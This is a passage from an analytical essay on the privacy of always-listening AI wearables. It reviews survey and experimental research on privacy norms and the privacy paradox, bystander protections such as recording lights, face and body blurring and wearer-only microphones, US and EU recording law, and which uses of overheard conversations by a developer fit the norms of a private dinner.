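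Adding conditions also changed people's minds. One man thought that Amazon should not learn when he used the device, then accepted it if this would improve the product and Amazon asked him first. But the participants found going through even this small set of flows tiring, and one called it "worse than going to school". So asking users to settle every flow in advance is unlikely to work.

### Age, experience and country

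In Abdi and colleagues' results, each additional ten years of age lowered the odds that a person would accept a flow by about 14% when the recipients were other people and 8% when they were organizations. Yet Cuadra and colleagues cite a comparison in which people over 65 reported fewer privacy concerns about voice assistants than younger adults did. The two findings may be compatible, because people answer general questions differently from questions about specific flows. One of the five, aged 85, said she didn't care who found out what she said or did, but then objected to her doctor learning what time she had filled in a questionnaire.

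Experience with the devices is less consistently linked to acceptance. Owners of smart-home devices were slightly more accepting in the 2018 survey, by at most 0.17 points for any condition, and owners of smart speakers were more willing to share conversations in Tabassum and colleagues' study. But in Abdi and colleagues' study, people without a voice assistant were slightly more accepting than users, once the analysis adjusted for age, privacy attitudes and other traits. Where owners are more accepting, they may have grown used to the devices, or people who worry less may be more likely to buy them. Each person answered only once, so these surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

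There is much less evidence on differences between countries. Apthorpe, Tabassum, Frik and Tran, each with colleagues, surveyed people in the United States. Frik and colleagues cite a study across four countries in which people were mostly more worried about devices in their own homes than in other people's. That finding doesn't show whether a family in Jakarta would judge Maya's watch the same way a family in Chicago would.

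### From an answer to a norm

People can misjudge how they would feel about an information flow they have only imagined, so some researchers have tried to get closer to real life. Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, had 214 participants choose apps for a hypothetical always-listening assistant in a working mock store. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) infers norms from the information that real websites request in their forms, rather than from imagined cases. But companies write those forms, so people may merely put up with a question that appears on most of them.

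Another limitation is that Tran and colleagues surveyed only ChatGPT users, which excludes anyone who avoids it for privacy reasons. More importantly, their vignettes only cover information about the user, as do Apthorpe's and Abdi's surveys. Respondents in 2018 found sharing information with consent highly acceptable, but they were rating the device owner's consent to sharing the owner's own information, so the result doesn't support letting Maya consent on Ana's behalf. Surveys about bystanders are needed to find out whether people accept that.

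Even a perfect sample would yield individual opinions, whereas a norm is a shared expectation. Frik and colleagues point out that vignettes addressed to "you" may draw out personal preferences, and that a group's members won't all understand its norms in the same way. Averages can also hide a split. In Tabassum and colleagues' study, 30% of participants refused the assistant for every service they had suggested and 39% allowed it for every one, so an average would describe neither group.

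Abdi and colleagues suggest using their general rules as default settings that people can change. A survey majority is decent evidence for a default of not sharing, but much weaker evidence for a default of sharing. If an assistant refuses by default to send anything to advertisers, the few people who disagree can turn sharing on and have lost very little. If it shares with partners by default because 71% of ratings were favorable, it goes against the other 29%. As the researchers note, some people use smart devices to spy on or abuse their partners, and a victim may discover the setting only after the assistant has shared the information.

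## Does people's behavior show that they do not mind?

Many people who tell researchers that an assistant should keep quiet about what it hears also buy assistants, accept the terms and talk in front of the devices. The privacy paradox is the reported gap between the concern people express about privacy and how readily they give information away. Some commentators think behavior is better evidence of what people want than what they say. If they are right, the norms people describe in surveys mostly don't reflect what they want, and a developer could reasonably give those norms little weight.

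Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, calls this the "behavior valuation argument". He cites a 2008 *Wall Street Journal* column which concluded that "a close look at our actual behavior suggests we have gotten over it". Proponents of the argument often add that governments should regulate privacy less. Applied to Maya, the argument is that she bought a watch that listens, accepted its terms and still wears it every day, so she can't mind much what it does with what it hears.

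### Confiding in a sales bot

One of the earliest experiments on the gap also involved a talking machine. For *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001), Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt brought 206 volunteers, nearly all students, into a Berlin laboratory in December 2000 to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. They would spend their own money, and a lottery entitled one in ten to a 60% discount.

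The volunteers first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy, then signed a privacy statement. In it, 88 of them read that their data would go to a reputable European company that did not wish to be named, and saw a list of their rights under EU law. The other 118 read that their data would go to an anonymous entity and that the researchers did not know what it would do with the data.

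In the shop, an animated sales bot named Luci had 56 questions for each customer, each with a "no answer" button. Some were questions any salesperson might ask, such as how strong a zoom the customer wanted. The researchers deliberately included others that a camera shop had no good reason to ask, such as how photogenic or conceited customers thought they were. When 39 other people rated the questions beforehand, they judged about a third of those about cameras to be relatively illegitimate.

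Most shoppers answered most of Luci's questions, whatever they had said about privacy an hour earlier. Based on their questionnaire answers, about 30% of the 171 people in the final analysis were "privacy fundamentalists". The harsher privacy statement did not change how much people disclosed.

Luci is uncomfortably similar to a modern assistant, because people told it things partly in response to a friendly conversation. But the researchers also encouraged them to talk by asking for truthful answers and warning that the search engine would not work properly without them. In return, participants did get a personal list of ten recommended products. The two privacy statements were also more alike than they sound, since neither named the company that would receive the data.

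A 2007 article by Norberg, Horne and Horne gave the privacy paradox its name. It compared what people intend to disclose with what they actually disclose. Solove collects many similar findings. In a study by Acquisti and Grossklags, 87.5% of the people most concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. When Strahilevitz and Kugler asked people about Gmail's automated scanning of emails, they rated it 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a version without scanning. The median offer among those was $15 a year.

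An experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch is harder to dismiss. They let people buy a DVD from one of two online stores. One was a euro cheaper but required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and favorite color. Nearly everybody chose the cheaper store, although 95% had said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Cofone (2026) adds in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that buyers showed no preference between the stores when the prices were equal. Many of those buyers therefore gave up more sensitive information without saving any money.

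### Do worried people share less?

These experiments show that worried people share a lot, but not whether they share as much as everyone else. The paradox is a reason to disregard stated concern only if they do. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, address this with a correlation, *r*, between concern and sharing, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near zero would mean that concern has almost no relation to sharing, and a negative value means that people who worry more share less.

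*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and colleagues, 2017) pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but concerned people were less likely to use online services or share information, and more likely to take protective measures.

Three years later, a meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues concluded that the privacy paradox does exist. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun (2021) made a strong case against this conclusion. Yu and colleagues had mistakenly treated the absence of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect. Their own table also contained a significant correlation of −0.063 between concern and disclosure. They set it aside because they based their conclusion only on their model's direct path from concern to behavior, leaving out the path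 through intention. But if Ana worries, decides to say less and then says less, her concern has affected her behavior.

The model had errors as well. Yu and colleagues rejected a version with the direct path because its misfit score, 0.368, seemed to show a bad fit. But that version had so many free paths that it had to fit perfectly, so its score could only be zero or undefined. Dienlin and Sun reran the preferred version and got a misfit score of 0.08, ten times the published 0.008.

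Even so, the data from Yu and colleagues don't refute the paradox. Dienlin and Sun suggest treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The 95% confidence interval from Baruh and colleagues, −0.18 to −0.07, falls entirely outside that range, which counts against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues, about −0.12 to −0.01, overlaps with the range, so it is sensible to suspend judgment on those data.

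Later work mostly agrees with Baruh and colleagues. Dienlin and others surveyed the same people three times for a study published in 2023. As Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, summarize it, people who were more concerned than others shared less, and people who became more concerned than before also shared less than before. The second result is the more valuable one because it compares people with themselves, so it can't simply reflect lasting differences between cautious and careless types. In their own survey of 1,398 American social media users, Wang and colleagues found that concern about other users went with more protection against other users, and concern about institutions with more protection against institutions. (Dienlin had a hand in the critique, the three-wave study and this survey, so they are not three independent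 voices.)

*Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents, found that people who trusted a social network were the most likely to use it and to share things about themselves. Privacy concern and a feeling of control were associated with targeted privacy behaviors.

Worried people share slightly less. Even a correlation of −0.18, the strong end of the interval from Baruh and colleagues, would mean that concern accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how much people share. Stated concern is therefore not a good guide to an individual's behavior.

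Owning an always-present assistant doesn't show that people do not mind it, because those with privacy concerns may still own one and change how they act around it. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which concern about voice assistants was not significantly related to people's intention to adopt them, and another in which it did not reduce what people disclosed to them. But they also cite Lutz and Newlands, who found that people with more privacy concerns about smart speakers were more likely to turn the speaker off during private conversations and to delete its recordings. Those concerned about other people's access also watched their language around it.

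### Attitudes in general and choices in particular

Solove denies that there is a paradox. People who say they value privacy are describing a general attitude, whereas people who give Luci an answer are making a decision about one risk, with one kind of data, in one setting. A shopper may judge, perhaps correctly, that telling a camera shop about her holiday photos won't harm her. Her decision is little evidence of how much she values privacy, just as crossing a road is little evidence of how much she values her life. Solove also points out that people who share data don't give up all their privacy, because other protections remain.

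This is a good argument, and it fits contextual integrity well. A customer can tell a salesperson what she needs a camera for and still object if the shop sells her answer. But the argument goes too far if it means that no particular choice can ever count against a general attitude. People could then claim to value privacy enormously while never giving up anything for it. The DVD buyers' choice to ignore free privacy is at least some evidence of how much they cared about it in that setting.

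If Solove is right that the gap comes from comparing general attitudes with particular choices, though, it should shrink when researchers ask about the same thing that they observe. Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, reviewed 119 studies of how people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of disclosure. They checked whether each study's measure of drawbacks concerned the same aspect of privacy as its measure of disclosure. The measures were mismatched in 66% of the studies that found no significant link between the two, but in only 32% of those that found one. They also cite an analysis by Masur in which the choice of questions about concern accounted for roughly 55% of the variation in results.

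Studies can easily make this kind of mismatch with the five parameters of an information flow. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) examined 179 studies of privacy behavior, with an emphasis on connected devices, AI, augmented reality and big data. Of these, 79.3% specified no transmission principle, so readers cannot tell whether participants thought they were sharing in confidence, for a fee or under legal compulsion. Only 14.5% compared recipients of differing sensitivity, and only five studies defined most of the five parameters.

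Most of the studies that looked for a paradox in newer technologies still reported one. Without the parameters, though, these studies can't show whether people follow their contextual norms or ignore them. In an experiment on connected devices by Sun and colleagues, which Herriger and colleagues describe, participants disclosed less than they had said they would, the reverse of the usual pattern.

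### Why share what you would rather keep?

Even with perfect measurement, some people would give away information they would rather keep. Economists and psychologists have several explanations for this, and what a developer could conclude depends on which explanation is right.

The simplest explanation is that people weigh the drawbacks against the benefits and decide that the service is worth it, and no doubt they often do. Many connected devices, for example, are nearly useless without personal data, and Herriger and colleagues cite a study in which people who were more aware of a device's data collection were more willing to disclose. But people can accept a drawback and still mind it. The Gmail users who found scanning intrusive and kept their accounts may have wanted free email more than they disliked the scanning, and they could still prefer free email without it. People also need to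 know the drawbacks to weigh them, and Cofone cites a survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

On another account, people are biased and give too much weight to convenience today and too little to a harm that may arrive in five years. The way a choice is presented also affects them. Cofone describes a survey by McDonald and Cranor in which most of one group would not pay a dollar to avoid targeted advertising, while most of another group would not accept a dollar to allow it. Whether people value privacy from advertisers at more or less than a dollar therefore depends on whether they start with it, and an assistant's developer chooses that starting point when it sets the defaults.

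Resignation is a third possibility. Solove argues that managing one's own privacy is an endless task, involving thousands of organizations that combine data in ways nobody can foresee, and that giving up is a rational response. If so, people who feel that protection is futile should act less on their concerns. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite work by van Ooijen and colleagues in which people who felt more vulnerable to data breaches protected themselves more if they were less cynical, but less if they were more cynical. Wang and colleagues expected a similar result in their own survey, but instead found that concern and protection were more closely linked among cynical people. Their three questions about cynicism were mostly about whether people felt motivated to protect their privacy, which isn't quite the same as believing that protection is hopeless, so this result doesn't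 rule out resignation.

### Paying to wait

Cofone's own explanation is that people don't know what a company will do with their data or how likely it is to hurt them, so they reasonably give more weight to a benefit they can see. To an observer, this looks just like giving in to temptation, because in both cases someone who cares about privacy gives it up for something small and immediate.

Cofone designed an experiment to distinguish temptation from uncertainty by what people will pay for. People who know they give in to temptation will pay to limit their own later choices, much as some people refuse to keep junk food at home, while people who are uncertain will pay to keep their options open until they learn more.

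He recruited 357 people across the United States for a short online survey that asked, among other things, for their favorite Starbucks drink. As payment, they could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and have their name and favorite drink published on a promotional website, or take a $5 voucher and stay off the site. They could also wait a week, receive an email with more details about the website, and then choose. All the vouchers arrived at the same time, so waiting to choose didn't delay payment.

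Waiting was free for one group. For a second group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1. For the third group, deciding at once reduced the value by $1.

| Group | Private voucher now | Published voucher now | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

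When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% of participants (17 people) still waited, which Cofone interprets as paying for flexibility. When deciding at once cost a dollar, 10% (12 people) still locked in the private voucher, which he interprets as paying to resist temptation. Both numbers are small, as he acknowledges. He puts more weight on the large rise in waiting, from 22% to 61%, when there was a charge for deciding at once. Charging for waiting reduced waiting by a much smaller amount, and that change was not statistically significant.

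He concludes that uncertainty is the main reason people discount their future privacy. The experiment doesn't strongly support this. In the third group, anyone who waited could get an extra dollar on the same day as everyone else, so people who just wanted the money would wait too, however certain they were. In the same group, 29% gave up a dollar to have their names published immediately. Nobody needs to restrict their own future choices in order to disclose, so these people probably wanted to be done with the survey. Some of the 12 who supposedly paid to resist temptation may have wanted the same.

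Cofone has better support in how people talk about privacy. Dieters make resolutions, break them and feel regret, but people rarely describe oversharing with companies that way. They are more likely to be surprised or disgusted when they find out where their data went, which suggests that they didn't know beforehand. He admits that part of this rests on casual observation. He also allows that people may be both tempted to use an app and uncertain about what it collects. That combination seems right for a watch that makes life easier and sends transcripts somewhere its owner has never thought about.

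### What an assistant may infer from its user

None of these explanations justifies inferring from Maya's use of the watch that she approves of what it does with her conversations. She bought the watch as a package, and the studies of voice assistants suggest that adoption is one of the behaviors least connected to privacy concern. Her continued use is evidence that she finds the watch useful. To learn whether she accepts a particular information flow, a developer needs evidence about that flow.

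An untouched default is very weak evidence that people do not mind. If 29% of a group will give up a dollar rather than deal with one more email, many people will leave a setting alone just because changing it is a nuisance. A click on a prompt is somewhat better evidence, but the prompt's design can change the answer. In a gift card experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein that Cofone cites, people chose between a $10 card and a $12 card that gave them less privacy. The share who took the $12 card was 57.8% when it was listed second and 73.3% when it was listed first. If an assistant inferred its user's preferences from such clicks, its conclusions would partly reflect the order in which its developer had listed the options.

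Refusals deserve more weight than acceptances as evidence of what people want. Accepting is usually the quickest way to continue what one was doing, while muting a device or deleting a recording takes effort and gives up something useful. If Maya switches her watch off whenever Ana visits, the assistant can fairly infer that she doesn't want it to hear those conversations. If she leaves the watch on, she may not mind, or she may have forgotten about it.

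An assistant can rely on a specific "yes" from an informed user, but only for the information flow the user was asked about. Suppose Maya lets it give a restaurant her phone number to confirm a booking. The assistant should remember the recipient, the type of information and the condition along with the permission. It shouldn't conclude that Maya is relaxed about phone numbers, or relaxed in general. That would repeat the mistake Solove finds in the behavior valuation argument, and the assistant would then act on it.

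If Cofone is even partly right about uncertainty, permissions should also be easy to revisit. He favors clearer information about what companies do with data, and a right to have it erased once people understand the risks better. An assistant could show Maya where her information went last month and let her withdraw a permission. But withdrawal works only where the recipient will delete the data. Once an insurer has acted on an answer, Maya can't take it back, so an assistant should ask her before allowing a flow that can't be reversed.

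An assistant that asked its user about everything would bring back the endless task of managing one's privacy that Solove describes. He concludes that the law should regulate how organizations use and pass on data instead of giving individuals more settings to manage. Likewise, if most people will never open an assistant's settings, its protections have to be on by default.

### Maya's clicks and Ana's wishes

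In almost all of this research, people disclose information about themselves. Luci's customers described themselves, and Cofone's participants sold their own names. Peng and colleagues note that the cost-benefit model assumes people control their own information, and that researchers have therefore mostly studied self-disclosure. They contrast this with "other-generated disclosure", as when a friend posts a photo and tags someone. The friend's costs and benefits differ from those of the person tagged.

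Maya's choice can show only how much she values her sister Ana's privacy, however carefully she weighs her own convenience against the risk to Ana. Even a perfect behavioral measure of Maya's preferences would contain no information about what Ana wants.

The assistant may not be able to learn from Ana's behavior whether she minds. She kept talking in front of the watch, but she may not have known that it was listening, or may have wanted to avoid a scene. Even if she owns the same watch and finds it useful for her own notes, where she controls the settings, that wouldn't show that she accepts her sister's watch disclosing Ana's pregnancy to an insurer.

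## What is owed to people who never agreed to be heard?

A person who consents waives only their own claims. If Maya agrees to let the watch's developer read her messages, the developer no longer wrongs her by reading them. But Ana has her own claim over the news of her pregnancy, and Maya can't waive it for her, just as she couldn't consent to surgery on Ana's behalf.

People don't need permission for everything they say about others. Maya may tell a friend that her sister has a new job, because ordinary norms allow it. Consent matters when sharing information goes beyond what those norms allow, as when a company receives a transcript of the dinner. In that case, Ana has to give it.

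Asking everyone in earshot for permission rarely works in practice. One owner of camera glasses, interviewed for *Mind the Gap*, said that asking 100 people at a tourist site would make him miss the moment he wanted to capture. With speech, the request also tends to come too late, because a wearer seldom knows that a stranger is about to say something private. At a dinner for two, Ana's sister could easily ask, but Ana would find it awkward to refuse because she would have to object to her sister's watch.

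People may also agree without knowing what they are agreeing to. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 102 people about augmented-reality devices, in which many respondents did not know that such devices can infer physiological or internal states. Consent given for one purpose can also be used for another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a paper on an assistant that listens to conversations and offers its wearer hints, uses old recordings of meetings. The speakers had agreed to take part in research on meetings, not in a study that treats one of them as the user and everyone else's remarks as cues. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the people around the wearer cannot see or query the profile that the assistant keeps. It leaves the handling of their consent to whoever deploys the system.

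### Where bystanders and wearers disagree

*Mind the Gap* surveyed 293 people in mainland China as bystanders and 232 as wearers of camera glasses to compare the two groups directly. Both groups rated the same six scenes on seven-point scales. The scenes were a street with travel companions, a mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

On average, wearers found recording reasonable in every scene, with ratings from 5.92 on the street down to 4.17 in the gym, on a scale where 4 is neutral. Across the scenes, bystanders rated their privacy concern at 5.07, while wearers rated their concern about affecting bystanders at 4.59. Bystanders worried most about the gym and the hospital. The widest gap between the groups, 0.79 points, was at the private party, the scene most like Maya's dinner, so wearers may assume too easily that their friends won't mind.

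The survey also covered five things a wearer could disclose, such as the purpose of a recording and how long it would be stored, and five protections, such as face blurring and automatic deletion. Bystanders wanted significantly more than wearers would give on only two of the ten, sharing of the recording and prior consent. In the gym, the gap on sharing was one point. The paper calls the gap between the groups structural, which seems a little strong when they showed no significant overall difference on the other eight. Still, sharing and consent matter most for contextual integrity, because they concern the recipient and the transmission principle.

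Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop filming. Only 10% to 15% said they would simply accept being filmed, except in the meeting room, where 35% said so. That higher figure isn't reassuring, because colleagues probably feel least free to object there. People may also overestimate how readily they would confront a stranger.

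The researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups, and only 23.3% of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between gadget fans and everyone else. Familiarity with the glasses doesn't fully account for the gap, because bystanders were about equally concerned however much they knew about the devices, whereas concern fell with experience among wearers.

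### Lights, chimes and spoken notice

In a second study, *Mind the Gap* had ten researchers and designers and ten glasses owners rate twelve protections from descriptions and mock-ups. Nobody took part specifically as a bystander, which is a limitation because the protections are meant for bystanders.

The most common protection is a small light that comes on during recording. It adds notice to the transmission principle, but the same recipient still gets the same information about the same person. In the survey, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought such lights were sufficient. Respondents complained that the lights are too small, can't be seen in bright surroundings, mean nothing to people who don't know the product and are easy to cover.

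Evidence from actual use supports this. Gao and colleagues describe a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance and crowds could hide the recording light from other people, so the wearers had to do the explaining. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such devices, found that many bystanders did not know what the light was for. One owner reported that covering it did not stop the recording. Another liked how "sneaky" the glasses were, because a fiancée who objected to phone pictures didn't notice them. In EPIC's *AI wearables want to remember everything. What happens when we can’t forget?*, Sara Geoghegan, senior counsel at the American privacy group, also says that people may miss the light and that not everyone knows what it means.

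A recording light works even less well for a microphone than for a camera. People who can't see a camera's lens are usually out of the picture, but a watch can pick up the voices of people who can't see it.

Most people in the survey wanted something in addition to a light:

| Extra notice | Bystanders in favor | Wearers in favor |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A clearer visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
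| A message to nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer says so | 34.5% | 59.7% |

A chime or a recorded announcement reaches people who are looking elsewhere. But it changes only the transmission principle, and it is intrusive. One owner in the interviews called a loud voice during photography "so awkward", although half of the researchers chose sound alerts for places such as meeting rooms. An assistant that listens all day would have to chime again whenever someone new came within range. An alert can also come too late. Dellinger (2026), in *State AGs Have Some Questions About the Always-Listening Apple Watch*, notes that the watch plays a sound when its wearer calls up a transcript of the last 15 seconds, but by then the conversation has already happened.

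Spoken notice is the only option in the table that wearers liked more than bystanders did. Bystanders may doubt that wearers would remember or bother to give it. The great advantage of spoken notice is that the other person can answer. If Maya says "my watch is taking notes, is that all right?" and waits for a reply, she has changed the transmission principle from notice to consent, at least for what Ana understands the watch to do. The survey measured only whether people like the idea, so it can't show how often wearers would speak up.

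Telling people that an assistant is listening is worth much less if they have no way to refuse. "What's the point of awareness?" one glasses owner asked. "I know, but can I stop it?"

### Signals that a bystander can send

In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a phone system that blurs a bystander's face when the bystander signals for it. The bystander can swipe a hand across their face, wear a pin with a coded flashing light or carry an ultra-wideband tag, a radio device whose position the phone can measure precisely. The phone checks that the signal comes from near the right face, which makes it hard to signal on another person's behalf, and blurs the face before storing or sending the video.

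The researchers tested the hand gesture, the light pin and the radio tag on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The hand gesture took effect in about 160 milliseconds but worked only within three meters. The radio tag took about two seconds, worked in any light and could serve several people at once, but it requires special hardware. The light pin fell between the two. In a small preliminary user study, people strongly preferred the tag because it was discreet.

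This changes the transmission principle to "unless the subject objects" and the information type from a recognizable face to a blurred one. It does not cover voices. A watch that received Ana's signal would still have to work out which voice was hers, or stop listening altogether.

A more basic objection is that people can declare a preference only if they realize there is a device to declare it to, as *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) observes. They also have to learn the gesture or buy the tag, and every manufacturer has to respect that choice. An owner in the *Mind the Gap* interviews said that gestures move the burden from the person who records to the victim, and none of the owners chose gestures for public places. This seems right, because a system that treats silence as permission would expose most people most of the time.

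The opposite default is to block capture until a bystander agrees, for example by answering a request on a phone. Owners rated this 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but only 2.6 for usability. Gao and colleagues summarize a related study in which nine wearers and nine bystanders tried simulated requests to restore hidden faces. Protection by default could reassure the bystanders and frustrate the wearers. The bystanders' answers depended on who was asking and why, so a general "yes" to being recorded would not have reflected what they wanted.

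### Blurring, filtering and switching off

Automatic protection doesn't require bystanders to do anything. BystandAR, a system that Gao and colleagues describe, runs on a headset. It uses the wearer's gaze and voice to guess who is part of the conversation, then masks everyone else's face. In a test with 16 people, it protected 98.14% of bystanders and left 96.27% of the wearer's conversation partners visible.

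People can take part in a conversation without consenting to a recording of it, however. In Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's example, a wearer asks a stranger for directions, and the headset leaves the stranger's face unprotected because the wearer is looking at the stranger. It would leave Ana's face visible all evening for the same reason.

Hiding the face may not be enough, because software can recognize people by their build, clothes and walk. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole body with a gray rectangle before the video leaves the glasses. A cloud service can later replace the rectangle with a synthetic person who moves similarly. The researchers ran the glasses' share of the work on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, instead of real glasses.

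They then attacked their own system. Software that tried to identify people from the rectangles was right 10.86% of the time, about the same as chance. The movement data sent to the cloud was more revealing. A recognizer trained on the disguised movements still identified 26.2% of people, down from 90.25% without the disguise, so the disguise greatly reduced identification but didn't make people anonymous. Anyone the detector misses also stays visible.

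MIRAGE changes one parameter, the information type, from "this person was here" to "somebody was here". But it also creates information. It makes an encrypted face template of each bystander, so that the person could later agree to have the real image restored, and it sends the cloud a guess at each bystander's gender. A passerby might object to the template more than to the original video, even if only a trusted third party can release the key.

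Speech is harder to blur. A program could disguise Ana's voice perfectly and still leave the sentence "I haven't told them at work that I'm pregnant." It would have to remove her words too, and software that sorts speakers by voice must first process everyone's speech to decide what to discard. Whether that brief processing already wrongs anyone depends on where it happens and whether any data is kept afterward.

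Another approach is to switch capture off in certain places, using GPS or Wi-Fi to detect them. This stops the flow of information instead of changing one of its parameters. The interviewees rated it highest for privacy of all twelve protections, with 6.8 from researchers and 6.0 from owners. Between 60% and 70% chose it for sensitive spaces such as changing rooms. They were rating an idea, though, and they noted that GPS can't tell one floor of a building from another.

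Switching off works best where a place already has a clear rule. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes a gym with handwritten signs that forbid live streaming and ask members who film their exercises to keep other people out of view. A device could follow rules like those, but it could not work out from a restaurant's location how to treat Ana's news, since people at the next table may be discussing football.

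### Microphones that pick up only the wearer

A device can also leave out other people's speech from the start. MeMic, a prototype that Gao and colleagues describe, sits against the neck, senses the vibrations of the wearer's speech, and powers the microphone only while the wearer talks. A light shows when the microphone is on. The researchers tested the hardware briefly on 12 people and showed videos to another 150, who preferred MeMic to a continuously recording device on some measures of privacy and social discomfort.

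A microphone meant to pick up only the wearer's voice makes the wearer the sender, though it still records anyone who talks over them. More importantly, the subject of the information may stay the same. If Maya, the wearer, says "Pregnant! Does your boss know?", the microphone captures Ana's secret without picking up Ana's voice.

Wearer-only capture still suits strangers, because it requires nothing of them and they may never know the device was there. Maya has no claim to notes on what people at the next café table said, so they are owed a device that keeps none of it, except in an emergency. Her sister Ana is owed something different, because she chose to confide in Maya over dinner, and Maya may remember what she heard. Ana is owed notice of the watch, a way to say no without a scene, and confidentiality from whatever stores what she said.

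### The law of recording

American law is a poor guide to these duties, partly because it depends on who counts as a party to a conversation. Under federal law and in most states, one participant's consent is enough to record. By Dellinger's count, at least 11 states, including California, Washington and New Hampshire, require everyone's consent. Some states have separate rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

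Maya is part of the conversation at dinner, so in a state that requires only one party's consent, she can lawfully record her sister's secret without telling her. She isn't part of the conversation at the next table, and nobody there has consented. Recording it may still be lawful if the speakers couldn't reasonably expect privacy, as may be true in a crowded café. But the law more clearly permits her to record her sister than the strangers, even though recording her sister breaks a confidence.

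It is less clear whether a watch that keeps only text makes a recording. Dellinger quotes Apple's position that its listening features "do not create audio recordings" and so leave nothing to share or hand over. Dellinger replies that the software must still process the whole conversation to summarize it.

The federal wiretap law forbids people to "intercept" private conversations, which it defines as acquiring their contents with a device. Those contents include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of what someone said. A summary contains such information, so the absence of audio may not be a complete defense. A developer could answer that if a chip processes the sound and discards it at once, nothing has acquired the contents. That answer is weaker once the wearer has a readable note of what a stranger said. State laws have their own definitions, and the question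 remains open.

Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*, quotes an emailed statement from Michael Garrity, deputy chief of staff at New Hampshire's Department of Justice. Garrity said the department's privacy staff are "actively reviewing" the watch's features and have been in touch with Apple about how state law might apply. His statement mentions technology that "may capture or retain" audio without people's knowledge or consent. The reference to capture is notable because Apple's defense concerns only what the watch retains. The review does not establish that Apple broke the law, and the department declined to say more.

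As of December 7, 2026, no other state had confirmed to Cox that it had opened an inquiry. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not reply. A director at Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Cox that she had brought up the watch at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

For now, the person wearing the watch is responsible for complying with wiretapping law, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026). Apple advises users to be "mindful of those around you". It seems a lot to expect wearers to know the law in every state they visit, when Apple could build in a way to ask the people nearby for consent.

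The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data of every kind, so it covers a summary about Ana whether or not anyone calls it a recording. But the regulation exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so Maya's private notes on a family dinner are probably exempt.

The exemption has limits. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice refused a similar exemption to a woman who had put details about fellow church volunteers on a public web page. In the Ryneš case of 2014, it refused one to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath outside, although it accepted that he might have had other lawful grounds for filming. By that reasoning, using a watch to take notes on strangers in a café may also fall outside the exemption. National laws can go further. Germany, for example, makes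 it a crime to record someone's private speech without authority.

The exemption also protects only the household. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal processing. If the developer handles Ana's data, she may therefore be able to ask it for a copy or for deletion even though she never accepted its terms, but she would first have to find out that the watch had been listening.

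## What may flow back to the developer?

Once the transcript of Maya's dinner reaches the developer, the company's servers could write Maya's summary and then delete the transcript. Staff could read it to find out why the watch misheard a name, or train the next model on it. The company could also show Maya advertisements for prams, search the conversation for threats or give it to the police. These cases differ mostly in how the company uses the same words from Ana, and Datta wanted to add use to contextual integrity as a sixth parameter.

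The table judges each purpose by the norms of the dinner, where Ana was confiding in her sister.

| Purpose | What the developer needs | Verdict at the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a request | The relevant words, for a few seconds | Passes if Maya could properly have looked the matter up herself and the developer keeps nothing |
| Fixing faults | Usually a record of what failed, sometimes an example | Passes without the words; an example needs Ana's agreement |
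| Human review | A copy that a person can read or hear | Fails without Ana's agreement, because a stranger joins a private talk |
| Training models | Many conversations, often for a long time | Fails without Ana's agreement |
| Advertising | Facts that predict what Maya or Ana will buy | Fails, and does nothing for the purposes of a family dinner |
| Detecting abuse | A scan of what people say, and staff to check the results | Passes for Maya's own requests; doubtful for talk between the sisters |
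| Answering courts and police | Whatever the developer has kept | Passes for a valid order limited to what the case needs |

The answer would differ in other settings. Colleagues who know that a meeting recorder is running expect it to produce notes, but they don't expect a software company to learn from their trade secrets. A patient in a doctor's office could reasonably object even to a temporary copy, while someone giving a public lecture would have much less reason to object.

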